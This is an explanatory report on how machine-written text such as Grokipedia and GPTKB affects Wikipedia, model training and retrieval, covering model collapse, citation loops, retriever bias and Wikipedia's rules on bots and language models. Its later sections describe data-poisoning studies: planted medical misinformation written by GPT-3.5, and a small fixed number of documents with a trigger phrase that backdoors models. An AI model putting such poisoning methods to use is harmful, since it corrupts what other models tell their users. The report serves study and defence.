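Some of the sources were Grok's own answers. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that people had shared on X, Musk's social network. One was in a footnote to the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The conversation began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok's reply included a claim that later appeared near the start of the article. The researchers call this a possible case of "LLM auto-citogenesis". This loop is shorter than the one in the xkcd strip because no journalist has to repeat the claim.

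### Slant and accuracy

Vlahos and colleagues gave Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about government members from many countries to four language models, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral. Each model rated every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favor. Of the ratings for Grokipedia, 39% indicated bias, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia.

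The percentages depend heavily on the judge, since Claude rated only 25% of all articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. But all four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased on average. The difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia especially favored economically right-wing politicians and was less favorable to socially liberal ones, while Wikipedia favored the socially liberal. These results partly support Musk's complaint about Wikipedia, but not the claim that Grokipedia is more neutral.

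A possible flaw is that the judges may have learned from Wikipedia what neutral writing looks like. The researchers' instructions also defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does. When the researchers removed that definition and retested 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The wording of the instructions is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test can't rule out a preference that the judges acquired in training.

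Grokipedia had two articles about Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. One combined his career with that of a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002. The other was 5,600 words long and was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Adair found 32 errors in it, or one for every 175 words, and considered only seven of them inventions. His 700-word Wikipedia article had no errors, whereas at Grokipedia's rate it would have had four.

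This is a single biography, but few people could check it as thoroughly as its subject. Adair also saw advantages in Grokipedia. He thinks Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the web and can add balance. He faults his Wikipedia article for containing no criticism of his work.

### Other companies' chatbots cite it

In January 2026, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times in answering just over a dozen questions from The Guardian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. The citations appeared mostly on obscure subjects, and some supported claims about the historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already refuted. DigiBangla Tech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI’s Grokipedia in Responses* reported OpenAI's reply that it aims to use a variety of public sources and perspectives. Anthropic's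 Claude had also cited Grokipedia. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes The Verge's finding that products from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity had begun citing it too, though it was still a minor source.

Law's count from March 2026 is much larger. Ahrefs's database of millions of questions to AI systems and their answers contains 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Ahrefs estimates that Wikipedia got 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines as Grokipedia did. Relative to that traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. These comparisons are more informative than the totals, because the database isn't a record of what the public asks.

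The count may already be out of date. In April, Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia* (2026) reported that Grokipedia's visibility in Google and ChatGPT had fallen sharply. Grokipedia still received an estimated 6.7 million visits that June, according to DiResta and Robertson.

When Grokipedia cites conversations with Grok, one model's output can support another's answer. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about Verhofstadt, and it retrieves the Grokipedia article. ChatGPT can then repeat a claim and cite an encyclopedia whose source is a conversation with Grok. If the user then asks Grok for a second opinion, the two chatbots will probably agree. The second answer comes from a competing company but adds no evidence, because Grok supplied the claim in both.

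A citation shows that a chatbot retrieved a page, not that its developer trained on it. Speaking to Lawfare in August 2026, DiResta asked whether Grokipedia is entering training data. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish enough to answer that. The web pages in Olmo 3's training data predate Grokipedia, but later collections could easily contain it. Triedman and Mantzarlis, for example, have published a nearly complete copy of the launch version for anyone to download.

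Researchers could test for this much as Snoswell and colleagues tested for "vegetative electron microscopy". They would turn off a model's web search and ask it about errors that appear only in Grokipedia, such as an award from Manhattan College that Adair never received. A model that repeatedly produced such errors would very probably have learned them from Grokipedia or a copy of it.

### GPTKB, a knowledge base from one model's memory

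Grok can search for sources while it writes. The researchers behind GPTKB instead wanted to find out what a model produces from its weights alone, in structured statements like Wikidata's. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The researchers choose one starting subject. In the first run, this was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer.
2. They ask the model for facts about the subject in the form of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vannevar Bush, born in, Massachusetts".
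3. The model identifies which objects are named things, such as people or places.
4. Each new name becomes a subject, and the software repeats steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the end, the researchers consolidate the results, for instance by merging different names for the same relation.

The first run used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and stopped ten steps from Bush. It produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects in 27 hours, for $3,500. Ten steps are enough to reach that many subjects if each one leads to just over four new ones. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 to get 100 million triples from the stronger GPT-4.1.

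Researchers have a model write a whole knowledge base mainly to study the model. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) points out that ordinary tests reveal only whether a model can answer the questions researchers thought to ask. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced GPTKB, describes the contents as what models "know (or believe)" and warns that different prompts would give different results. A false triple is useful for studying a model because it records a mistake the model makes. But Hu and colleagues also present the method as a way to build knowledge bases automatically. In a work that people consult for facts, the same triple is an error, and the total number of triples doesn't show how many are true.

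Earlier knowledge bases of this kind mostly identified subjects by name, which can lead to the same mistake Grok made with the two Bill Adairs. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) uses the context of each fact to separate people who share a name and to merge different names for the same person. It has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million subjects. Users can inspect the original triple behind each fact and the decision about whom or what it refers to. These records go back only as far as the model's answer, so users can see why a fact is in the knowledge base but not whether a published source supports it.

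### Who can correct an error, and how

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | GPTKB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can correct an error | Almost anyone, in most articles | Grok; readers can only suggest changes | The researchers, by producing a new version |
| Visible history | Every saved version, with its date and account | A log of suggestions and decisions, some of them mislabeled | How each fact entered version 2.0 |
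| Checkable source for each claim | Required by policy, though footnotes can be missing or fail verification | Many citations, including some to Grok's own answers | None outside the model |

Errors are easier to correct on Wikipedia than in a model-written encyclopedia, because a person who knows the right answer can change the article, cite a source and argue with anyone who objects. On Grokipedia, Grok has to accept the correction, and from April to September 2026 even a perfect correction had no effect. Someone who finds an error in GPTKB can correct a downloaded copy, but other people's copies will still contain the error.

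Wikipedia's volunteers can also use what Grok finds, even though their rules limit AI drafting. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study in which Leung and Strumpf tracked 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies before and after Grokipedia's launch. Those with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more views and human edits, and editing increased most where the two articles differed most.

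## Does learning from this text make later models less truthful?

Machine-written text in training data could harm a model in two ways. The model could lose rare knowledge and produce less varied text, a general decline that researchers call model collapse. It could also learn particular false claims, such as the wrong date for the Corrow bridge, without getting worse at anything else. Model collapse has had far more publicity, but single errors are probably the bigger problem for a reference work.

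### Model collapse in the simplest case

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, a process in which each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

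The process is easiest to follow with a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. This has a mean, where the curve is centered, and a variance, which measures how widely values spread around the mean. Suppose a statistician wants to model people's heights:

1. The statistician measures *n* people and fits a curve to their heights.
2. The curve generates *n* invented heights, and the statistician discards the real ones.
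3. The statistician fits a new curve to the invented heights, generates *n* more from it, and repeats.

With the usual maximum-likelihood fit, each round multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/*n*), because the fit measures spread around the sample's own mean, and a sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one. After 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance is left with *n* = 100, and about 99% with *n* = 10,000.

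The mean also drifts, because each sample is slightly off-center and the next round starts from that sample's mean. With *n* = 100, the center of the hundredth curve is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from the true mean, and the curve's standard deviation has shrunk to about 0.6 of the original.

Statisticians often calculate a variance by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the average variance across runs from shrinking. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any one run still approaches zero over many rounds, with probability 1. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the variance shrinks in nearly all the others. For the maximum-likelihood version, which divides by *n*, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that the number of rounds until collapse grows in proportion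 to *n*, so collapse could be very slow with the large samples used in practice.

Rare facts can disappear sooner than common ones. Suppose a fact accounts for one sentence in a million, and each model writes a million sentences for the next one to learn from. The fact will appear once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all, in which case no later model in the chain can learn it. For a fact ten times as common, the chance of losing it in one round is about 1 in 22,000.

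Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue each passage, then trained the next generation on the continuations. They measured each generation's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. Training on the real text cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on machine-written text, had higher perplexity. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

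The text became strange. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

This experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because OPT-125m has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3 and no developer trains a new model only on the previous model's output. The bell curve example does not depend on the model's age, but it also assumes that each new model is trained only on the previous one's output.

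### Keeping the old text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens without that assumption. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The new stories replaced the old ones in one version of the experiment, while in the other the researchers added them to all the earlier ones.

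When new stories replaced old ones, the models' error on the original kind of story rose over the generations. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. The accumulating collection was also larger, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers ran a third version with the same growing amount of text, all of it from the latest model. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

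They explained the result with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In this setting, they could calculate the error exactly. If the first model's error is 1, the error in later generations is as follows:

| What each generation trains on | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output, always the same amount | 10 | 100 | None |
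| The latest model's output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The error in the last row stays low because the collection grows. By the tenth generation it is ten times its original size, so random errors in one batch shift the result by only a tenth as much and add only a hundredth as much to the squared error. Relative to the first batch's contribution, the additions sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that developers could also prevent the error from growing without limit by having each model generate enough additional data, though this takes more computing.

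Accumulation can do harm even when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. The language experiment began with machine-written text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in TinyStories.

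The effect may depend on whether information from outside keeps coming in. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model with no stable source of data. In the study's example, one model trains only on another's output but doesn't collapse, because that other model learns only from stable sources.

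### What a small share does

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that adding more training data can stop improving a model if as little as 1% of the data is synthetic, meaning drawn from a distribution that differs from the real one.

They also used linear regression, this time with a mixture of real and synthetic data in which the synthetic share is *p*. As the amount of data grows, the error from random noise normally disappears, but if the synthetic share stays fixed, an error of about *p*² times the mismatch between the two kinds of data remains. For example, a model trained on 99% real and 1% synthetic data ends up about 1% of the way from the right answer to the synthetic one, and the error is the square of that distance.

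The remaining error is one ten-thousandth of the mismatch at a 1% share and one twenty-fifth at 20%. "Collapse" here means that more data stops reducing the error, and at a 1% share the error left at that point could be too small for anyone to notice. Dohmatob and colleagues confirmed the pattern in experiments with GPT-2 models. They also found that larger models generally degrade more when the mismatch is large, although very large ones may become more robust again.

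*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found the same remaining error in models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that also underlies language-model training. The error therefore comes from the mixture of data, not from how Dohmatob and colleagues fitted their models.

A single share for the whole collection can be misleading, because errors in an encyclopedia are spread unevenly. Even if only 1% of the text in a training collection is wrong, every page that mentions the Corrow bridge may give the wrong date, 1887. For that date, *p* is effectively 1, and a model that learns from those pages gets the full error.

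### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they use the term for different things. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject. Under three of them, collapse means that a model's average error rises at all, rises catastrophically or rises without limit. A fourth is a change in how much a model gains from more data. The other four are the loss of nearly all variety, the disappearance or blending of whole groups of data, the disappearance of rare cases, and the appearance of invented data that the original data would never contain.

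Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result, depending on how they define collapse. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team that ran it called the increase collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. The dispute remains unsettled, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of the term.

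The definitions of model collapse that matter most for a reference work are the disappearance of rare cases and the appearance of invented data. Average error is a poor measure of either. For example, a model could lose information about every village bridge in a country while its average error barely rose. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the theory about accumulating data covers only average error, and that researchers have not connected the other kinds of collapse to how data accumulates.

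They also calculated how long total collapse would take in a simple model where each generation only resamples the previous one's data. With as much text as is publicly available, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing it. Rare facts would disappear much earlier, so this result is reassuring only about total collapse. They forecast that average error will not rise catastrophically, but that models will lose some rare data, at a speed nobody yet knows. Two of them, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, had also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they were partly judging their own research.

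### Which assumption fits an encyclopedia?

Volunteers edit Wikipedia rather than replacing it whenever a new model comes out. Most of what people wrote before ChatGPT is still there, and editors keep adding facts from books and newspapers. Developers can also go back to old dumps, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. Accumulation therefore describes Wikipedia much better than replacement does, and Wikipedia is unlikely to cause general collapse.

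A dump of current articles contains only one version of each article, so when an editor has a chatbot rewrite a paragraph, the new wording replaces the old in the next dump. If this happened to 1% of the older text each year, about 90% would still have its original wording after ten years, compared with about 35% at a rate of 10% a year.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss an intermediate case in which all the data accumulates but each new model trains on only a sample of it. Developers who filter the web do something similar. The error appeared to stabilize in experiments, but no one had proved that it must.

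In some other reference works, machine-generated text comes closer to replacing human writing. Machine translation made up much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, and hardly anyone added new writing in the language. Grok apparently rewrote much of Grokipedia in a single day, though it also uses outside sources, so even there the loop isn't closed.

The record so far fits this. Models have kept improving since 2022, even as machine-written text has spread to about a quarter of web pages, by Visokay and colleagues' estimate. Better training methods could be hiding some damage, but a catastrophic collapse would be hard to miss.

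### Learning a particular false claim

A model can be good on average and still repeat a falsehood from its training text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this. The team replaced small parts of The Pile, an open dataset from GPT-3's time, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Security researchers call such deliberate tampering data poisoning.

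The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes how the researchers had GPT-3.5 write false but scholarly-looking articles about chosen medical subjects. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 31 billion tokens each, of which 0.5% or 1% came from those articles, and models with 4 billion weights on 105 billion tokens. They then prompted the models with phrases such as a disease name followed by "treatment", and people reviewed the output for harmful content.

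In one test, vaccine misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens out of 100 billion. According to results quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*, the 2,000 articles used cost $5 to generate, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. The headline's claim that this much misinformation compromises "the whole thing" goes well beyond a 4.8% increase. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, but that figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of a model trained on clean data.

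Such a small share can matter partly because all of it concerned one subject. If 10 million of the 100 billion tokens were about vaccines, the false articles would be 0.001% of all the text but a tenth of the text about vaccines. The million tokens in those articles would also equal only about 0.03% of the Wikipedia text available to Olmo 3's developers.

The test probably overstates the danger from honest mistakes. It used thousands of articles that all pushed in the same direction, whereas errors in chatbot paragraphs are scattered over many subjects. The models were also small and had only learned to continue text. Developers train today's chatbots much further before release, and a chatbot that searches the web may find a correction.

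### Does the number of false documents matter, or their share?

TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Meta's Llama 2, which trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is twenty times as many articles for twenty times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the falsehood's share of the training data.

Research by Anthropic gives a reason to doubt that clean text dilutes the effect of a few planted documents. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, the planted documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and taught models to produce gibberish after that phrase. A small, constant number of these documents was enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Anthropic trained each model on 20 tokens per weight,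 so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

A trigger phrase differs from a false fact because nothing else in the training text contradicts it. A false claim about vaccines, for example, appears alongside many correct ones. The Corrow date is more like the trigger phrase, because almost no other page gives a date for the bridge. If the comparison holds, larger training collections will do little to correct errors on obscure subjects, although they should help with well-known ones.

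However, a model may not learn an obscure claim. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge models could store when each fact appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in training. The Corrow date appears in an article, in a Wikidata statement, on a travel page and on a newspaper's website. Even if a developer trains on all four several times, the date may appear too few times for the model to produce it reliably.

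During training, a model is therefore most likely to learn errors that many websites have copied and few have contradicted. For example, hundreds of websites repeated the nickname "Brazilian aardvark" while it was still an undetected joke. A model that uses retrieval can pick up an error from a single page.

A model that has learned a false claim can also make it more convincing. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review from October 2026, describes models that add causal explanations and scientific-sounding language to false stories from their training data. An editor who asks such a model about a false claim may get back both the claim and reasons to believe it.

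### Do models learn which sources to trust?

Allen-Zhu and Li also ran tests in which seven-eighths of the training text was junk. When the junk resembled random facts, the models stored much less of the useful knowledge unless the researchers trained them for much longer.

The researchers then put a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph. The models recovered part of the lost capacity. After 300 exposures to each useful fact, they stored about as much as models trained without junk had stored after 100. The models learned from the training text alone that marked passages were worth storing.

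In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) argue from a related experiment that ordinary training can teach a model to give more weight to some sources than to others. Suppose statements in the training text carry one of two labels, and those under the first label usually agree with the rest of the text while those under the second usually don't. Learning the statements under the first label improves the model's later predictions. The model could learn this difference and then give more weight to a new statement under the first label, even though nothing else in the training text confirms it.

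If models rely more on sources that are usually accurate, a false sentence in Wikipedia would do more harm than the same sentence on an ordinary website, because the mostly true statements around it would make models more likely to treat it as true. If machine-written errors became common enough in Wikipedia, later models would learn to rely on it less. That would limit the harm, but it would also reduce the influence of Wikipedia's true statements.

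It is less clear whether real models get the information they would need. A web address is an obvious label, but a developer may remove it before training, as the Allen Institute removed the markup from Wikipedia articles. The encyclopedia's style might serve as a label instead. If so, chatbot text in the same style could benefit wherever it appears, including on Grokipedia.

An error in Wikipedia is probably also more harmful than one elsewhere for two simpler reasons that don't depend on learned trust. Developers such as OpenAI have given Wikipedia extra weight in training, and other websites copy it, so a model may see one false sentence many times. But Wikipedia also has more people looking for errors than most websites do, so an average sentence in it is probably less likely to be wrong. Alber and colleagues' supplement classifies Wikipedia as a "stable" source because of this checking,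 but notes that vandalism in less popular articles may go undetected.

Researchers could measure this directly by training two copies of a model on the same text, but with a set of false claims placed on Wikipedia pages for one model and on ordinary web pages for the other. That would be expensive for a large model.

A cheaper test would use errors that already exist. Olmo 3's training data is public and includes the March 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Researchers could use the page histories to find errors in that copy that editors later corrected and, for comparison, similar errors that editors had corrected before March 2023. They could then ask the model about both groups with web search turned off. If it repeated the errors from the March 2023 copy more often, it probably learned them from Wikipedia or from sites that copied it. Searching the training data for each claim would help show which.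 The closest case so far, "vegetative electron microscopy", shows that models can absorb a single mistake in this way, but that phrase came from outside Wikipedia.

### When a model reads a rewritten page

Retrieval gives a model the text directly, so the effect of machine-written pages is easier to test. Huang and colleagues tested it on articles from 2020 to 2024 on Wikinews, a volunteer news site that the Wikimedia Foundation hosted. They had GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each revise the articles and write a set of multiple-choice questions about them. They later added a revision by the newer Gemini 3.

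They then had several models answer the questions from memory, with the whole article, or with the three passages that a retrieval system ranked as most relevant. The table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy on 1,857 questions that it wrote itself, averaged over all five years.

| Text | Three retrieved passages | Whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Original article | 86.6% | 95.9% |
| Revised by GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 95.5% |
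| Revised by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.7% | 88.0% |
| Revised by Gemini 3 | 84.5% | 93.2% |

Without any text, GPT-4o mini answered 74.9% correctly. Its own revisions therefore made almost no difference to its accuracy, while those by Gemini 1.5 Flash lowered it by about 5 to 8 percentage points. Gemini 3's revisions lowered it less, which suggests that newer models preserve more detail when they rewrite.

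The losses came largely from missing or blurred details. The revised sentences were often true but no longer contained the answer. One original article said that NASA released a pallet of old batteries from the International Space Station on March 11, 2021, but the revision said only "March 2021". Another revision left out the type of aircraft that helped rescue a ship's crew. A third compressed a passage about the war in Ukraine so much that a model attributed the French president's question to the United Kingdom.

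The test favors the originals because the models wrote the questions from them, so a revision can only keep the answer or lose it. Huang and colleagues also gave the simple instruction "Revise the following news", while a careful editor would give more detailed instructions and check the result. Still, people consult an encyclopedia for exact dates and names, and an editor who is only polishing the prose may not notice that one is missing.

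DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, unexpectedly did better on the same questions from memory than with passages from the original articles, by about 7 to 11 percentage points in every year. Its instructions were to use the passages, and it apparently dropped correct answers when the retrieval system found the wrong passages. A model that drops a correct answer because of an irrelevant passage might well do the same for a relevant passage with a false date.

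### Which pages do retrieval systems choose?

A false page can affect an answer only if the retrieval system selects it. Many systems use a neural retriever, a model that picks the passages closest in meaning to the question. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which such retrievers ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones with similar meanings, a pattern researchers call source bias.

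The paper attributes source bias to training. Developers train a retriever on questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant. If the relevant passages share superficial features, such as certain wording, the retriever can learn to look for those features. Machine-written text that has them then gets an advantage.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also points to training but finds that it can bias retrievers toward either machine-written or human text. Retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search questions, consistently came to favor machine-written text, and training on machine-written collections strengthened this preference. Training on a collection derived from Natural Questions made them favor human text instead. Training on a collection of scientific claims had no consistent effect.

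Earlier researchers had suggested that retrievers favor predictable text, which language models tend to write. The second study tested this and found that predictability did not explain the results. It doesn't establish why some human-written collections produce the bias and others don't, so a company that runs a search product would have to test its own retriever.

The bias does no harm when two passages give the same correct fact in different words, but it matters when they disagree. Suppose the county archive publishes the correct date for the Corrow bridge and the machine-written travel page gives the wrong one. If both pages are about equally relevant but only one fits into the model's input, a slight preference for machine-written text is enough to produce the wrong answer. An editor who uses the same search tool to check the date would have the same problem.

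### Tests that can miss the damage

Developers usually judge a model by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Alber and colleagues found that their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. One of those benchmarks has 1,273 exam questions from all over medicine, so a model could be wrong about one subject and lose very few points. A model that had learned a few thousand false dates would also lose very few points on a broad benchmark.

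Machine-written text can also get into benchmarks. Huang and colleagues tested this with Flores, a set of Wikipedia sentences with human translations in many languages. Developers use it to score translation systems by how closely their output matches the human translations. The researchers replaced the human translations in 11 languages with GPT-4o mini translations and rescored three families of translation systems.

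When Huang and colleagues replaced every reference translation in a benchmark with GPT-4o mini's translations, most scores rose. On a 100-point scale, Meta's NLLB system went from 87.04 to 96.75 in French, while one from the University of Helsinki went only from 88.39 to 89.40. The Helsinki system fell from slightly ahead to well behind although neither system had changed, presumably because NLLB's output was closer to GPT-4o mini's style. A benchmark with only a few machine translations would be distorted much less.

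## What do Wikipedia's rules let bots, AI agents and chatbot users do?

Wikipedia's volunteers decide who may edit the encyclopedia and with what tools, though they can't control how developers train or test their models. Editors of each language edition make their own rules, mostly through open discussion. The English edition's rules for bots are much older than chatbots and rely on operators to ask for permission before they start. Its rules on language models date mostly from 2025 and 2026, and editors have tightened them several times.

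### How a bot gets permission

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an account is a bot if it makes changes without further human decisions once someone has launched it. To run one on the English edition, a person goes through these steps:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name. Its user page identifies the operator's own account.
2. The operator files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run, and where other editors agreed that they wanted the task done.
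3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers with experience of writing and running bots, usually approves a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. Other editors comment on the request and the trial. If the bot works properly and the task has support, the group approves it.
5. A bureaucrat, a volunteer who can change an account's rights, gives the account the bot flag. This lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from the public list of recent changes.

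People check a bot's individual edits less closely than a person's, so most of the scrutiny comes before approval. Each approval covers a particular task, and a completely new task usually needs another request. The bot's operator remains responsible for every edit. Volunteer administrators can block a bot that runs without approval or does something outside its approved task.

A bot normally makes no more than 20 edits a minute. At that rate, a faulty bot could still damage 1,200 pages in an hour. Many operators provide a stop button on the bot's user page.

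The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, because a program can't anticipate every case where the change would be wrong. Editors can agree to exceptions, usually for removing vandalism. ClueBot NG, which has done this on the English Wikipedia since 2010, uses a machine-learning classifier to score new edits and undoes those that score above a set threshold. It sometimes undoes good edits, and the policy allows such a bot if editors have accepted how often this happens.

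ClueBot NG judges text without human involvement, much as an AI agent does. But it has one narrow task, and anyone who disagrees with it can restore the edit. It doesn't write article text, so the only errors it can introduce are old ones that it brings back by undoing a correction.

Anyone creating articles in bulk also needs approval, even if a person helps make each one. Editors never agreed on what counts as bulk, although nobody opposed a suggestion of more than 25 or 50 articles. Since a 2022 decision, most mass-created articles have had to cite at least one independent, reliable source that covers the subject in some depth.

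The bot policy also applies to people who edit like bots. Anyone who makes large numbers of edits with errors that an attentive person would not make must stop, whether or not a program was involved, and an administrator may block the account if they don't. Editing quickly is not an offense in itself. This rule covers someone who pastes unread chatbot paragraphs into fifty articles in an afternoon, but it is little help against someone who adds one wrong date to the article on Corrow.

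### From a failed proposal to a ban

Wikipedia editors first tried to regulate chatbot text through a proposed policy on large language models. It would have let editors add machine-written text if they checked it by hand, including its references, and disclosed which model had produced it. The proposal never reached consensus. Ellia Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup later told 404 Media that early attempts at broad policies had failed because most editors opposed AI content but disagreed about how to deal with it.

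Editors agreed more easily on narrower rules. By November 2025, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* listed rules against using AI-generated images and against citing machine-written text as a source. Another rule let editors strike out or collapse obviously machine-written comments in discussions.

The most important of these narrow rules is G15, a criterion for speedy deletion that editors adopted in August 2025. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that editors were worried people could generate bogus content faster than anyone could delete it. Editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for seven days, but under G15 an administrator could delete a page immediately if it had signs that any reasonable human review would have removed. In *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, carwilb quotes the three signs: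 text meant for the chatbot's user, implausible references that don't exist, and nonsensical citations. An offer to expand the next section would be an example of the first.

G15 still requires fairly strong evidence. 林 reported in October 2026 that editors have to rule out ordinary explanations for a bad reference, such as a typing error or a dead link, and that a single citation problem isn't enough. A detector's score isn't enough either, however high. The page's creator can contest the deletion beforehand or ask for a review afterward.

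The original G15 was much better at catching careless contributors than inaccurate articles. The most common fault in Wiki Education's audit was citing a real source that didn't support the text. An administrator can't see that without opening the source, which slows down a deletion process meant to be quick.

Wikipedia editors adopted their first guideline on writing articles with language models on November 24, 2025, according to Willison (2025). Its only instruction was not to use the models to generate new articles "from scratch", so an editor could still paste a machine-written section into an existing article. Many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder, as Adair reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026).

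Lebleu proposed a replacement with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup. An editor told 404 Media for *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* that, by then, more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and editors were overwhelmed. The Signpost's *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) relays Lebleu's explanation that editors who had been cautiously optimistic about AI were becoming worried. Editors accepted the new guideline on March 20, 2026, by 40 votes to 2, according to Maiberg at 404 Media.

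### What the March 2026 guideline permits

A Wikipedia guideline now prohibits editors from using large language models to generate or rewrite article content, except for copyediting and translation. Editors should generally follow guidelines but may sometimes have a good reason not to.

An editor may ask a model to suggest improvements to the editor's own writing and adopt some of them after review, provided the model adds no content. The guideline also warns that a model can change the meaning so that the cited source no longer supports the text. Suppose an editor writes that the Corrow footbridge "probably opened in 1897, according to the parish council", and a chatbot shortens this to "opened in 1897". The shorter version keeps the date but states it with more certainty than the source does. An editor checking only for new facts could easily miss the change.

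The translation exception has stricter conditions. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, editors must know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate, remove anything the model invented, and check the original article's sources. They may put a raw machine translation into a draft only if they tag it as needing review by someone skilled in both languages. Many of the Open Knowledge Association's translators would not have met the language requirement, and the association's later check by a second model doesn't cover the original article's sources.

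Under the March guideline, editors should not seek sanctions against someone on style alone, because some people write like chatbots. They should also consider whether the text meets the core content policies and look at the person's other recent edits. This is sensible given how often detectors misclassify text. It also makes it hard to prove a violation by someone who uses a chatbot carefully and whose footnotes support the text, though such a person also does less harm.

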